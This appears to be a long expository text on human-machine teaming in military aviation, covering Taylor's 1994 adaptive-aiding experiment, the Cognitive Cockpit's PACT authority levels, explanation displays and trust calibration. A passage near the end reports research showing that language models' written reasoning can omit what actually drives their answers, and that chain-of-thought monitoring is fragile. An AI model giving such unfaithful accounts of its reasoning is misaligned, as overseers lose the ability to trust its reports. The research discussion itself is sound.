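At the Cambridge workshop, Taylor reported an experiment with his colleagues Shadrake and Haugh at the Defence Research Agency. They wanted to know what happens when a computer that adjusts its help to the situation gets the adjustment wrong, and in particular whether measures of performance, trust, awareness and teamwork would reveal the failure.

Twelve members of the agency's staff took part, none of them aircrew. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program that simulates three aircraft tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, which was always manual, they used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window. In the monitoring task, they watched four gauges and corrected any that strayed. In the fuel task, they pumped fuel from supply tanks to keep two main tanks at a set level. The computer could do none of the work in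 the monitoring and fuel tasks, part of it (the "aided" setting) or all of it.

Each person went through four five-minute scenarios, each of which became busier as it progressed. The computer alone decided when to change its level of help. In the two co-operative scenarios, the help increased with the work. One of the two variable tasks became aided and stayed that way, while the other became aided and then fully automatic. The two scenarios with badly timed help, which the researchers called "unco-operative", began in the same way. Then, soon after an especially busy period started, the computer warned that it was about to take over one task completely, but handed it back to the person instead.

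Participants had five minutes of practice before each scenario, and the order of the scenarios varied from person to person. The researchers told them that the computer's judgement was imperfect and that they might have to compensate for it.

The program recorded seven measures of performance, including tracking error, the time taken to reset gauges and deviations in the fuel tanks. After each scenario, participants rated 17 items related to trust and awareness on seven-point scales. Some items concerned qualities of the computer, such as its reliability and predictability, and others concerned the participants' confidence in themselves. Two items separately measured the trust the situation demanded and the trust the participant gave. Participants also completed the short form of SART, from which the researchers calculated the usual total. At the end of the session, they rated the system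 on 21 dimensions of teamwork from Taylor and Selcon's model, although the published results list only 20.

None of the participants' ratings differed significantly between the scenarios with good help and those with bad help. After the co-operative scenarios, participants rated the computer slightly higher on four of five measures of its performance and trusted it slightly more. Average trust was 4.23, close to the middle of the scale. The SART total was slightly lower after the co-operative scenarios, the opposite of what one would expect if better help improved awareness.

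The computer warned people that it would take over a task and then failed to do so. Only three of the 12 people noticed, even though each had two chances. Most of the others did the extra work themselves without realising why they had to.

The clearest difference in performance was in the fuel task, where participants allowed significantly larger deviations in the tanks in one of the co-operative scenarios than in the other three scenarios. Taylor and colleagues explained that the task had been fully automatic in that scenario and that people could do it better by hand. But in their method, they describe the task as only aided in that scenario and fully automatic in the other co-operative one. One of these statements must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the task was aided or fully automatic when performance was worst. Some participants said that the automation seemed worse than doing the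 work themselves.

The researchers also looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together. Four groups accounted for 62 per cent of the variation. The largest consisted mostly of ratings of the computer's performance, and the next of ratings of the participant's own accuracy and confidence. Ratings of understanding were related to how well people performed, which fits Taylor's earlier finding that understanding is the most useful part of SART. These patterns are tentative because they come from at most 48 sets of ratings (12 people in four scenarios), and the four sets from each person are not independent.

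On the teamwork dimensions, the system scored high for goals and low for structure and processes. Most of its ratings fell between the benchmarks for good and poor teamwork from Taylor and Selcon's earlier study, but variety of expertise and conformity to norms scored below the poor benchmark. Participants gave these ratings only once, after all four scenarios, so the study could not test whether the teamwork scale distinguishes good help from bad.

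### Why the ratings did not change

Taylor and colleagues thought participants could not tell the demands of the task from those the aid created. When the computer handed the fuel task back, the participant had more to do, on the same screen and at a time when the work was already getting busier. To recognise a failure, a person would need to have a clear expectation of what the computer should have done and notice the difference. The researchers suggested that people who compensate smoothly are likely to blame themselves for any errors, so their confidence in the computer can stay the same while its help gets worse.

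This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that only three people noticed the failure, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers could have done so by giving half of the participants a separate display of what the computer was doing. If most of those people had noticed the failure and lowered their ratings, the shared screen would probably have been the cause.

There are other reasons why the ratings might not have changed. With 12 people, a comparison of two conditions has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a large difference (0.9 standard deviations) and will usually miss anything much smaller. The conditions may also have been too similar, since they differed for only part of a five-minute scenario and on one task out of three, and nothing serious depended on the result. If the automation was worse than manual control, handing a task back may even have helped. Participants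 also expected imperfect help and began with only moderate trust, so they had little trust to lose. Taylor and colleagues called for a longer, riskier and more demanding task, and questioned the automation software and the screen design.

The experiment therefore gives one example of how trust ratings and SART can miss bad help, but it does not establish that they are insensitive to it in general. Someone who has not noticed a failure has no reason to report less trust, so an unchanged rating can accurately record the person's attitude without showing how well the machine worked. Three people in 12 noticed the failure, but with so few people, the proportion in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 57 per cent.

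The researchers could easily have added a more direct question. After each scenario, they could have asked who was controlling the fuel pumps during the last minute and checked the answer against the computer's record. Like the questions in SAGAT, this one has a correct answer, and people who had missed the change would have got it wrong.

The computer in the experiment also followed a script and had not learned its behaviour. It changed its level of help at set points in each scenario, whatever the participant was doing. A real adaptive aid is hard to predict because the aid and the operator influence each other, and the experiment lacked this two-way influence.

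Taylor and colleagues nevertheless supported a rule known as the "First Law of Adaptive Aiding", under which a computer may take tasks from a person but not give tasks to one. If a design had to let the computer return tasks, they wanted it to check first that the operator was willing and ready. They also thought that a written label might not be enough to show who was doing what, and suggested pictures or a dialogue. Their results gave this some support, since most participants had missed a warning on the screen.

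### Joint Concept Note 1/18

Teaming was part of official British military thinking by 2018, when the UK Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), a long-term view of AI and robotics in war. The ministry's concepts and doctrine centre argued that the force that best combined people and machines would have an advantage over the force with the newest algorithm. It wanted operators to be able to vary how much they left to the machine, with people still responsible for judging risk. These ideas resemble those of the workshops, as does the note's list of what makes people trust a system, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The documented link is institutional. The preface acknowledges work by Dstl, a successor to the agency where Taylor ran his experiment, and the chapter on teaming describes trials in which Dstl and QinetiQ tested how many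 unmanned systems one operator could handle in 2016. That chapter cites neither the workshops nor Taylor and Selcon's model. American researchers had worked on the same ideas for decades, so the resemblance alone does not show that the ministry took them from Farnborough.

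## Authority, delegation and the interface

When a person and a machine share a job, the best way to divide it can change within minutes. A drone operator may check every vehicle a program marks on a quiet night, but want the program to report straight to headquarters when six convoys move at once. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to change the division of work. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an autopilot, whose share of the flying the pilot can adjust at any time. In adaptive automation, the machine makes the change itself, for instance when sensors suggest that the pilot is overloaded.

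Adaptable automation gives operators the extra job of deciding when to hand work over, and they have to do it when they are busiest. A pilot who has fainted can't do it. Adaptive automation removes that job, but it may surprise operators or change without their noticing, as it did for most participants in Taylor's 1994 experiment.

Experiments have not settled whether it is better for the system or the operator to switch a task between manual and automatic control. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people watch gauges and manage resources alongside a tracking task that could be manual or automatic. In one experiment, participants' brain signals triggered the switch, and in the other, participants switched the task themselves. Those with the brain-triggered system reported less workload and knew more about the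 gauge settings, which fits the idea that switching adds work. But the two systems were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than if people had been randomly assigned to one system or the other.

Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found some advantages in 2012 and 2013 for adaptable automation, which the user controls. Under high stress, people using it worked more actively and felt more confident than people whose automation adjusted itself. Help triggered by a drop in a person's performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand.

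Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust developed in a healthier way when events or the operator's condition triggered changes in the automation and the system made those changes visible. The studies covered work relevant to industry, so the findings may not apply well to a cockpit in combat.

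### The Cognitive Cockpit

The Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project tried to combine the two approaches. Its computer could change the level of help during a flight, but only under rules the pilot had agreed beforehand. Taylor, Bonner and colleagues (2000), in *Cognitive cockpit engineering*, called this "context sensitive aiding". The project ran for three years at DERA's Centre for Human Sciences in Farnborough.

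The idea came from an older, less popular one, a "safety net" that would take over a fast jet if the pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn or became disoriented, and return control once the pilot recovered. Researchers had wanted such a system since the late 1980s. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a NATO symposium in April 2002, reports that pilots gave it only guarded acceptance and that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The three researchers wanted a system that would start helping before the pilot was incapacitated, so that it would seldom need to override anyone.

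One of the cockpit's three main modules, the Situation Assessment Support System, monitored the aircraft, its surroundings and the progress of the mission, and recommended actions. Its developers based its rules on interviews with experts about their tactics. If a radar-guided missile threatened the aircraft, it might recommend jamming the radar, turning across the beam and releasing chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar. It could advise only on situations covered by its rules. By 2002 the team had demonstrated the system's advice on defending the aircraft and finding a new route, but still needed experts' help to write the rules for a disoriented or unconscious pilot.

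The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's condition from four kinds of information:

- bodily signals, such as brain activity, heart rate, breathing and the electrical conductance of the skin;
- behaviour, such as where the pilot was looking and which controls the pilot was using;
- the pilot's own ratings of how demanding a task was;
- the context, such as the aircraft's height, the forces on the pilot and any threats nearby.

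From these it estimated the load on the pilot's eyes, ears, hands and thinking, as well as alertness, stress and current intentions. Each signal is ambiguous on its own, so the designers combined them. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an aircraft accelerating with its nose down. The inner ear can't distinguish this from level flight. A pilot who looks outside will see the error at once, but one studying a map will not. The aircraft's instruments show that the nose is down and the speed is rising. The pilot's gaze is on the map, and activity at the back of the head suggests that the brain is busy with spatial information. Together, the signals suggest that the pilot doesn't know about the dive and is unlikely to notice it.

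The third module, the Tasking Interface Manager, combined the output of the other two with the mission plan. It kept lists of pending, active and completed tasks, compared them with what the pilot was doing, and adjusted the displays and the level of help. It could present a message at any of five strengths, from background information to a command the pilot could hardly ignore. For example, it might first show "Check altitude" as a hint, then later give "Pull up" by voice and on the helmet display.

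### When the pilot feels fine

Taylor and colleagues argued that the cockpit could "cancel" all three recognised types of spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a wrong sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. Type I is the most dangerous because the pilot does not know that anything is wrong and so sees no reason to act. In Type II, the pilot knows and is trying to cope. In Type III, the pilot knows but cannot overcome the disorientation.

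Their own analysis suggests that the Cognition Monitor would help least with Type I. They expected the pilot's brain activity, heart rate and speech to be normal, because the pilot feels fine. The only behavioural clues would be a gaze fixed inside the cockpit and a failure to correct the aircraft's path. The strong evidence would be the aircraft's drift towards the ground, and ordinary ground-proximity warnings already use that kind of evidence. The monitor might still help by showing that the pilot had not looked at the warning, but eye tracking alone would be enough for that.

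False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that a monitor wrongly signals disorientation in one of every 100 minutes of normal flight, and that a real case occurs once in 200 flights of 90 minutes each. On these invented figures, crews would get about 180 false alarms for every real case and would probably stop paying attention. Taylor and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the monitor. They report that disorientation accounted for 20.2 per cent of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000 and killed 60 people. They add that preventing disorientation would have saved all 60, which is true but doesn't show how many of them this cockpit would have saved.

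### PACT and the contract

The project's scheme for dividing authority, PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), has been its easiest part to reuse. Michael Bonner and Robert Taylor devised the scheme, which gives each task one of six levels.

| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Does the task with full authority |
| 1 | At call | Gives advice if the pilot asks | Does the task with full authority |
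| 2 | Advisory | Gives advice | Decides whether to accept the advice, and acts |
| 3 | In support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Gives advice, then acts unless the pilot cancels | Can cancel the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

The names of levels 1 to 4 were taken from the Army's terms for the support one unit gives another, so that military users would understand them quickly. The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. If the pilot does nothing, perhaps because of distraction, the action is blocked at level 3 but goes ahead at level 4, even though the two settings look close together in the table.

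The pilot and the computer work under a "contract" for each task, a term that Taylor and colleagues borrowed from aircrew who co-operate in air defence. The contract sets a default level, the other levels the computer may use, and what triggers a change. Pilots can keep their usual defaults, choose levels while planning the mission, or change them in flight by voice, touchscreen or switches on the stick and throttle. The computer can also change a level, but only as the pilot has agreed. The pilot keeps authority over a task even when the computer is responsible for doing it.

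The release of chaff shows how a contract works. The default is level 5, at which the computer releases chaff without the pilot's approval. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. Level 4 lets the pilot veto a release, level 2 leaves the pilot to act on the computer's advice, and level 0 leaves everything to the pilot. When there is plenty of chaff, wasting some matters less than releasing it too late, which could lead to the loss of the aircraft. As the supply runs down, the pilot may want to save some for the flight home. Taylor and colleagues don't explain why the contract excludes levels 3 and 1, but a pilot could use the system to look up the conditions for each change of level.

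In the storyboard for the project's demonstration, a radar-guided missile system tracks the aircraft when less than 30 per cent of the chaff is left. The contract moves the task from level 5 to level 4, and the message changes from "Auto Chaff" to "About to Chaff". The practical change is small. The pilot gains a few seconds to stop the release, but the computer still releases the chaff if the pilot does nothing.

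This arrangement meets much of what aircrew demanded at Cambridge in 1994. The computer can take a task or give one back only in circumstances that the pilot has approved, and the pilot can always overrule it. A pilot can still be surprised by a rule that he agreed to several hours earlier, particularly if several rules take effect at once. Taylor and colleagues called the plans "provably correct", meaning that an engineer can check every rule. But ten tasks with three permitted levels each give 59,049 possible combinations, too many to rehearse with a pilot.

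A drop in level also returns work to the pilot. In 1994, Taylor and his colleagues had opposed this unless the computer first checked that the person was willing and ready. A contract signed on the ground shows that the pilot is willing, but not that the pilot is ready when the level changes.

### What the demonstration showed

The team demonstrated the cockpit to the Ministry of Defence at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a fast-jet test pilot, flew a simulated low-level attack set between 2015 and 2020. After the attack, two missile systems threatened the aircraft. One missile exploded nearby and caused a fuel leak, and O'Dell had to find a new route to a safe airfield with the computer's help. He flew the sequence successfully several times.

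The demonstration showed that the three modules could work together and that a skilled pilot could use six levels of help in a fast, complicated situation. This was an achievement in 2001, since much of the earlier work on electronic crewmembers had produced separate expert systems for narrow jobs. One scene in the storyboard suggests what the Cognition Monitor could add. The chaff dispenser has failed, and the pilot is looking down, trying to restart it, while a missile approaches from the left. The monitor detects that he is not looking at the missile, and the computer repeats the warning until he acknowledges it.

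The demonstration did not test whether the cockpit made pilots safer or more effective. The designers had made the mission hard enough to defeat a pilot without the cockpit's help, but they report no flights without it for comparison. The demonstration used one pilot, O'Dell, an experienced test pilot who had advised the team during the project. After the first run, he also knew what was coming. An ordinary squadron pilot meeting the missiles for the first time might have understood the messages more slowly.

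Taylor and colleagues added the disorientation episode to the storyboard afterwards and worked through the cockpit's response on paper, so nobody flew it. In the episode, the pilot is busy comparing routes and does not notice that the aircraft is losing height. The monitor detects that he is under stress, and the computer tells him to check his altitude. He is stressed because missiles have just damaged his aircraft. This makes the case easier than the one in their own analysis, where a pilot with Type I disorientation shows no stress.

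The storyboard also unintentionally shows how two of the contract's rules can conflict. After concluding that the pilot's capacity is reduced, the computer raises the jamming equipment and the flares from level 3 to level 4. But it lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short. The pilot therefore has to fly any such manoeuvre himself, just after the computer has judged him less capable than usual. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and a pilot might well have agreed to both in the briefing room. The designers needed to test them together, with pilots who were tired or frightened.

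### From one cockpit to many drones

Later British work put more emphasis on the operator's control over changes in autonomy. QinetiQ, which employed most of the Cognitive Cockpit team after 2001, distinguished adaptable autonomy, where the operator adjusts the level and initiates the change, from adaptive autonomy, where tasks are rebalanced automatically. Its studies and experiments favoured letting the operator decide when to switch. The American researcher Gloria Calhoun also favoured the adaptable approach in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022).

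This preference is sensible when the operator sits safely in a control station, because the case for adaptive automation was always strongest for incapacitated pilots, and an operator on the ground will not lose consciousness in a tight turn. But a drone operator may have more machines to manage. With four aircraft and ten tasks for each, PACT would require 40 separate settings, and an operator who had to adjust them all during a mission would have little time for other work.

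One solution is policy management, in which the operator sets rules for whole groups of machines or tasks. A policy might let every aircraft reroute around bad weather but require the operator's approval before any crosses a border. The operator states this once, and the software applies it to all four aircraft. A policy is a contract on a larger scale and has similar problems. If the only way around a storm lies across the border, the two rules conflict, and the designers must have decided beforehand which takes priority. An operator who wrote the policy with one aircraft in mind may not foresee what happens when all four turn back and ask for approval at once.

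QinetiQ calls adaptable or adjustable autonomy the "current destination" in its account of HATAS, a project with Dstl on people working with autonomous systems. It expects a later generation of systems to be much more adaptive, with AI throughout, and uses the term "human autonomy teaming" only for that generation. The project is meant to prepare people for the change. This is wise, because a scheme for deciding who does what does not by itself make a partner's behaviour predictable.

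### A contract with a learned partner

PACT could govern the vehicle-marking program with few changes. At level 3, the program would propose a vehicle report and the operator would have to authorise it. At level 4, the report would go to headquarters after ten seconds unless the operator cancelled it. Engineers could enforce these limits with ordinary software between the program and the radio. At level 3, that software would block any report the operator had not authorised, whatever the program had learned. Engineers can check this software without understanding the program's weights, which is the most useful feature of a contract when the machine partner is a learned program.

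A contract can therefore limit when, where and how often the partner acts, and which actions it may take. The conditions for changing levels are harder to write. The computer can count the remaining chaff, but a rule such as "drop to level 3 in snow" needs a reliable snow detector. If that detector is also a learned program, it may fail in the same weather as the partner.

A rule based on the program's own confidence is easy to write but has a different problem, which is that retraining can change what the confidence figure means. Suppose the contract lets the program report at level 4 whenever its confidence is above 90 per cent. In one week, the summer version sends 200 such reports, of which 190 are right. After retraining on winter video, the new version sends 300, of which 240 are right. The program has found 50 more vehicles, but false reports have risen from 10 to 60. Nobody has broken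 or changed the contract, but the operator agreed to the 90 per cent threshold based on the old version, when 95 per cent of these reports were right rather than 80 per cent.

No contract could fully specify *how* the program should recognise a vehicle, because nobody can write down all the rules. The ministry's contract with the supplier could include the nearest substitute, a performance requirement such as no more than five false boxes in every 100 on an agreed set of video. This would be useful, but the operator has to decide about one box at a time, and an error rate over many pictures doesn't show which ones the program will get wrong.

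The levels also depend on the person having time to judge a proposal. A pilot can understand "About to Chaff" in a second or two. If a planning assistant built on a language model produces a three-page plan at level 4, with 30 seconds to cancel, the staff officer has formal authority over a document he has not read. Level 3 is safer because the plan goes out only if he authorises it, but an officer in a hurry can authorise a plan unread too. The contract for such an assistant should set the review time according to the proposal's length and consequences. It could also divide the plan, so that the assistant may choose the format of a table by itself but not the route of a convoy.

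The authority levels agreed for the old version should also lapse when the assistant is retrained. After an update, the software could return every task to level 3 or below until the operator has worked with the new version and chosen the levels again. Crews would find this tedious with monthly updates, and some would restore their old settings. The reset would at least show them that the assistant had changed, which the unchanged screen does not. It would not help when an assistant's answers drift without an update.

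### Explaining what the machine is doing

Operators who can't specify how a machine behaves may still be able to follow what it is doing. Displays that show its state, intentions and reasons make it more "transparent". Before DERA was broken up, Penney reported from Farnborough for *Flight International* on the agency's cockpit research. The report quotes Helen Dudfield, who helped to run that research, on "automation surprises", when a machine does something unexpected. As computers merged the data from more sensors, pilots would see a finished picture and might have little access to the data behind it. Dudfield asked how they could be given confidence in the picture.

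Some evidence supports transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when the system was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see was no better than a fixed setting. Dudfield had told Penney that giving operators more options improved their performance, but she meant different ways to do a task, and choosing how much explanation to read may simply be another task. It makes sense for designers to find a good level of detail and keep it fixed, at least until there is evidence that choice helps.

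The right measure of an explanation is accuracy of use, which means accepting the machine's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation that only made operators agree more often would improve their results with a good machine and worsen them with a bad one. Asking operators whether they found the explanation helpful would not show whether it led them to use the advice more accurately or just to agree with it more often.

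Designers of a rule-based aid can make its explanations accurate because they have the rules. When the chaff level changes because less than 30 per cent is left, the display can give that as the reason. But the designers still have to match each message to the right rule. In the Cognitive Cockpit's storyboard, the pilot asks why the levels have changed and the computer replies "Reduced pilot capacity - SD countermeasure" (SD stands for spatial disorientation). That explains why the flares went up to level 4, but missile avoidance went down to level 2 because fuel was short. A pilot who believed the message would misunderstand the second change. Any engineer could easily correct the error by comparing the message with the rule.

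A learned partner may have no rule to compare. The vehicle program could highlight the part of the picture that supposedly led it to draw a box around a shed, and the planning assistant could write a paragraph on why it prefers the northern route. Either explanation can be convincing without matching what drives the behaviour. An operator who accepts a wrong explanation will predict the partner's behaviour badly, and with more confidence than an operator who had no explanation.

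Testers can check some explanations by changing the factor they cite. If the displayed explanation is that the program boxed the shed because of its outline, testers can alter only the outline and run the program again. Suppose the planning assistant recommends the northern route in 70 runs out of 100, with an intact bridge as the stated reason. Testers can change the orders so that the bridge is destroyed. If the assistant still recommends the northern route in about 70 runs, the bridge was probably not the reason. An explanation that fails this test should not be on the screen. Even a large drop would not prove that the explanation is complete, because other details might matter as much.

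Miles Turpin and colleagues did something similar with language models in 2023. They gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a sensible explanation of a decision can leave out a cause that the experimenters introduced.

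Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is a tempting source for an explanation display because it already exists and is in plain language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes it as a valuable but imperfect and fragile opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that allow people to oversee such systems, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

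That research is mostly about catching dangerous behaviour, whereas a staff officer only needs to know when to accept a route. A written reason can still help if it cites facts the officer can check, such as whether the bridge is open, because the officer then doesn't have to trust the assistant's account of its own reasoning. Similarly, an enlarged picture of what is inside the vehicle program's box may help more than any statement about why the program put the box there.

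A trial could test whether explanations add anything beyond such facts. One group of crews would see the partner's real explanations, a second would see explanations taken from other, similar cases, and a third would see none. All three would get the same recommendations, some right and some wrong. If the first two groups were equally good at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones, the content of the explanations would not be helping, however much the crews liked them. If the second group did worse than the third, false explanations would be doing harm, and the ministry would have a reason to test the explanations again each time the supplier retrained the model.

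## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude to a machine, reliance is what the person does with its output, and trustworthiness is whether the machine is good enough to be relied on. One can be high while another is low. A drone operator watching six convoys may have a low opinion of the vehicle-marking program but forward every box it draws because there is no time to check. Another may think highly of the program and still search the picture by hand on a quiet night. Neither operator's behaviour shows whether the program is trustworthy.

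In *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review, Lee and See describe how people's beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which leads to an intention and, if circumstances allow, to an action. They define trust as this attitude, an expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the action, which also depends on workload, operators' confidence in their own skill and the effort of switching the machine on. Lee and See therefore concluded that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

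### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See took this idea partly from Bonnie Muir's 1987 work on trust between people and machines. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is misplaced distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot the plane down.

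Trust needs good resolution as well as good calibration on average. Resolution is Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust follows differences in the machine's ability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it barely rises when the vehicle program's accuracy goes from 60 to 95 per cent. Trust should also be specific to the function and the moment, so that an operator relies on the program for trucks on open roads but not for trucks under trees, and becomes warier when snow starts to fall.

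Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to make errors of omission, such as missing a truck because the program did not mark it, and errors of commission, such as reporting a tractor as a truck because the program marked it as one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

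People with a trusting attitude do not always show more automation bias. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people with low scores detected only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to suit the machine, but think this needs more research.

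### Dstl's trustworthiness scale

On Dstl's trustworthiness scale, a person rates seven dimensions from 1 to 7. Five match PAS 754, a British software specification from 2014. According to BSI, the British standards body, it identifies safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security as the aspects of trustworthy software. The other two, dependability and predictability, come from research on trust. Lee and See describe a 1985 theory of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, in which trust rests first on a partner's predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Dstl's scale sensibly omits faith, which describes the person who trusts rather than the machine.

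The table gives the software meanings in the words of the Trustworthy Software Foundation (TSF), slightly shortened, and adds evidence that a tester could collect without asking anyone for a rating.

| Dimension | Meaning | Evidence for the vehicle program |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Operating correctly | Share of boxes that are right, and of vehicles found |
| Dependability | Behaving consistently | Differences in accuracy between days, places and weather |
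| Predictability | Performing as planned | Operators' forecasts, compared with what the program did |
| Availability | Operating when required | Hours in working order, out of the hours needed |
| Resilience | Recovering from errors quickly and completely | Time to recover from a fault that testers cause |
| Safety | Operating without causing harm | Hazard analysis and incident records |
| Security | Staying protected against malware, hackers and accidental misuse | Results of attacks by a test team |

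Under the software standard, organisations secure these properties through controls. TSF counts 30 principles and 150 techniques in the full set, and advises organisations to match the level of control to the harm a defect could do. ISO/IEC (2022) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A separate Dstl guide, *Assurance of AI and autonomous systems*, covers how Dstl works out its confidence in a system's safety and trustworthiness. When Dstl turned the same words into a questionnaire, it changed what they measure. In Lee and See's chain, a rating of a machine's reliability is a belief that comes before trust, and it may differ from the machine's actual reliability.

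Operators and developers both used the scale in Dstl's trials, which is useful because they know different things. An operator can tell after a week whether the program was available when needed, but cannot observe its security unless someone attacks it. The developers may have seen the results of such attacks, but they have an interest in a good score and may never have watched a crew use the program at night.

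If operators rate predictability at 3 and developers rate it at 6, the average of 4.5 matches neither group's rating and hides the gap between them, which is the useful result. Perhaps the program did what its developers intended, but nobody explained this to the operators. Averaging across the seven dimensions would be worse, because a program that scores 7 on six of them and 1 on security would still average 6.1.

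A person's rating can be evidence about a machine if the person has had a fair chance to observe the property being rated. A pilot who misread the old three-pointer altimeter and landed safely might never have known of the mistake, so Rolfe's counts of misreadings were better evidence than ratings would have been. Dstl could test how closely its reliability ratings match a program's accuracy by giving operators several versions whose accuracy testers already know. If operators rated a version that was right 90 times in 100 above one that was right 80 times, the rating would be a somewhat valid measure of the program. Otherwise, it would still be worth collecting as a measure of what operators believe.

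### When the machine gets worse and the operator does not notice

An invented example shows how trust, reliance and trustworthiness can diverge after an update. A program makes 100 recommendations, and 10 are wrong. The operator accepts 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 81 of the 90 right ones. The supplier then retrains the program, and in the new conditions 20 recommendations in 100 are wrong. The operator's habits have not changed, so the operator still accepts 70 per cent of wrong recommendations and 90 per cent of right ones.

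| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 7 | 14 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 9 | 8 |
| All recommendations accepted | 88 | 86 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong | 8% | 16% |
| Operator's trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 |

Twice as many errors now reach headquarters, but the operator has no reason to change their trust rating. They did not recognise the 14 errors, and the rise from 3 to 6 in the wrong recommendations they correctly rejected is easy to overlook among 100. Most participants in Taylor's 1994 experiment similarly failed to notice that the computer's help had got worse. In Lee and See's terms, the operator's calibrated trust has become overtrust, because the machine is less reliable and the operator trusts it as much as before.

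Many behavioural measures would also miss the change. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five that suit military aviation: following the machine's recommendations, handing it tasks, overriding it, leaving it alone, and the time taken to respond to its prompts. A computer can log all five without interrupting the operator. But the operator in the example behaves as before, so the log would show 86 acceptances instead of 88, and probably similar response times.

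To catch the change, testers have to know which recommendations were right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures for AI-assisted decisions, treats reliance as separate from trust and judges it case by case, because a person can trust a system that merely agrees with them. A tester would sort every decision into one of four groups: right advice accepted, right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted and wrong advice rejected. The number of wrong recommendations accepted would then rise from 7 out of 10 to 14 out of 20, but the percentage would stay at 70. Testers who reported only the percentage would conclude that nothing had changed, because it measures the operator's habits rather than the team's output.

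In service, nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, so the ministry would need to audit a sample afterwards. Among 200 accepted reports, an auditor could expect to find about 16 errors before the update and 33 after it. The ministry could also ask operators, "How many of the next 100 recommendations will be right?" This is a better question than "How much do you trust the program?" because the answer can be compared with the program's actual accuracy, which a score on a seven-point trust scale cannot. An operator who still answers 90 after the update, when accuracy is 80 per cent, is wrong by 10.

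More caution would not necessarily help. Suppose the operator hears about the update and becomes warier, accepting only 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 56 of the 80 right ones. Compared with the old habits, this stops 6 false reports but loses 16 true ones, which is an improvement only if a false report does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a lost true one. Whether the operator's reliance is appropriate therefore depends on the mission as well as on the program's accuracy.

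Trials also contain too few errors to measure any of this precisely. An operator who accepts 7 of 10 wrong recommendations might have a true acceptance rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. Testers can plant more errors, but operators who meet many errors become more careful, so the trial would make them look more careful than they will be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Spreading the planted errors over many crews and long sessions would be better, although it costs more.

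### "Performing as planned"

Predictability on Dstl's scale means performing as planned. This definition suits an autopilot, and it suits the aircrew at Cambridge in 1994 who wanted no surprises. It is less suitable for a partner that is valuable because it finds solutions nobody planned. For example, while staff officers are choosing between a northern and a southern route, a planning assistant might point out that a ferry could carry the convoy across the river in half the time. An officer who applied the definition strictly would have to give the assistant a low predictability rating for this useful suggestion.

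The definition also leaves open whose plan is meant. The assistant has no written specification, so there may be no developers' plan to compare it with. The mission plan could be the standard, but the assistant's job is to improve that plan. Officers would probably rate the assistant against their own expectations, and their ratings would rise as they got used to it, even if it had not changed.

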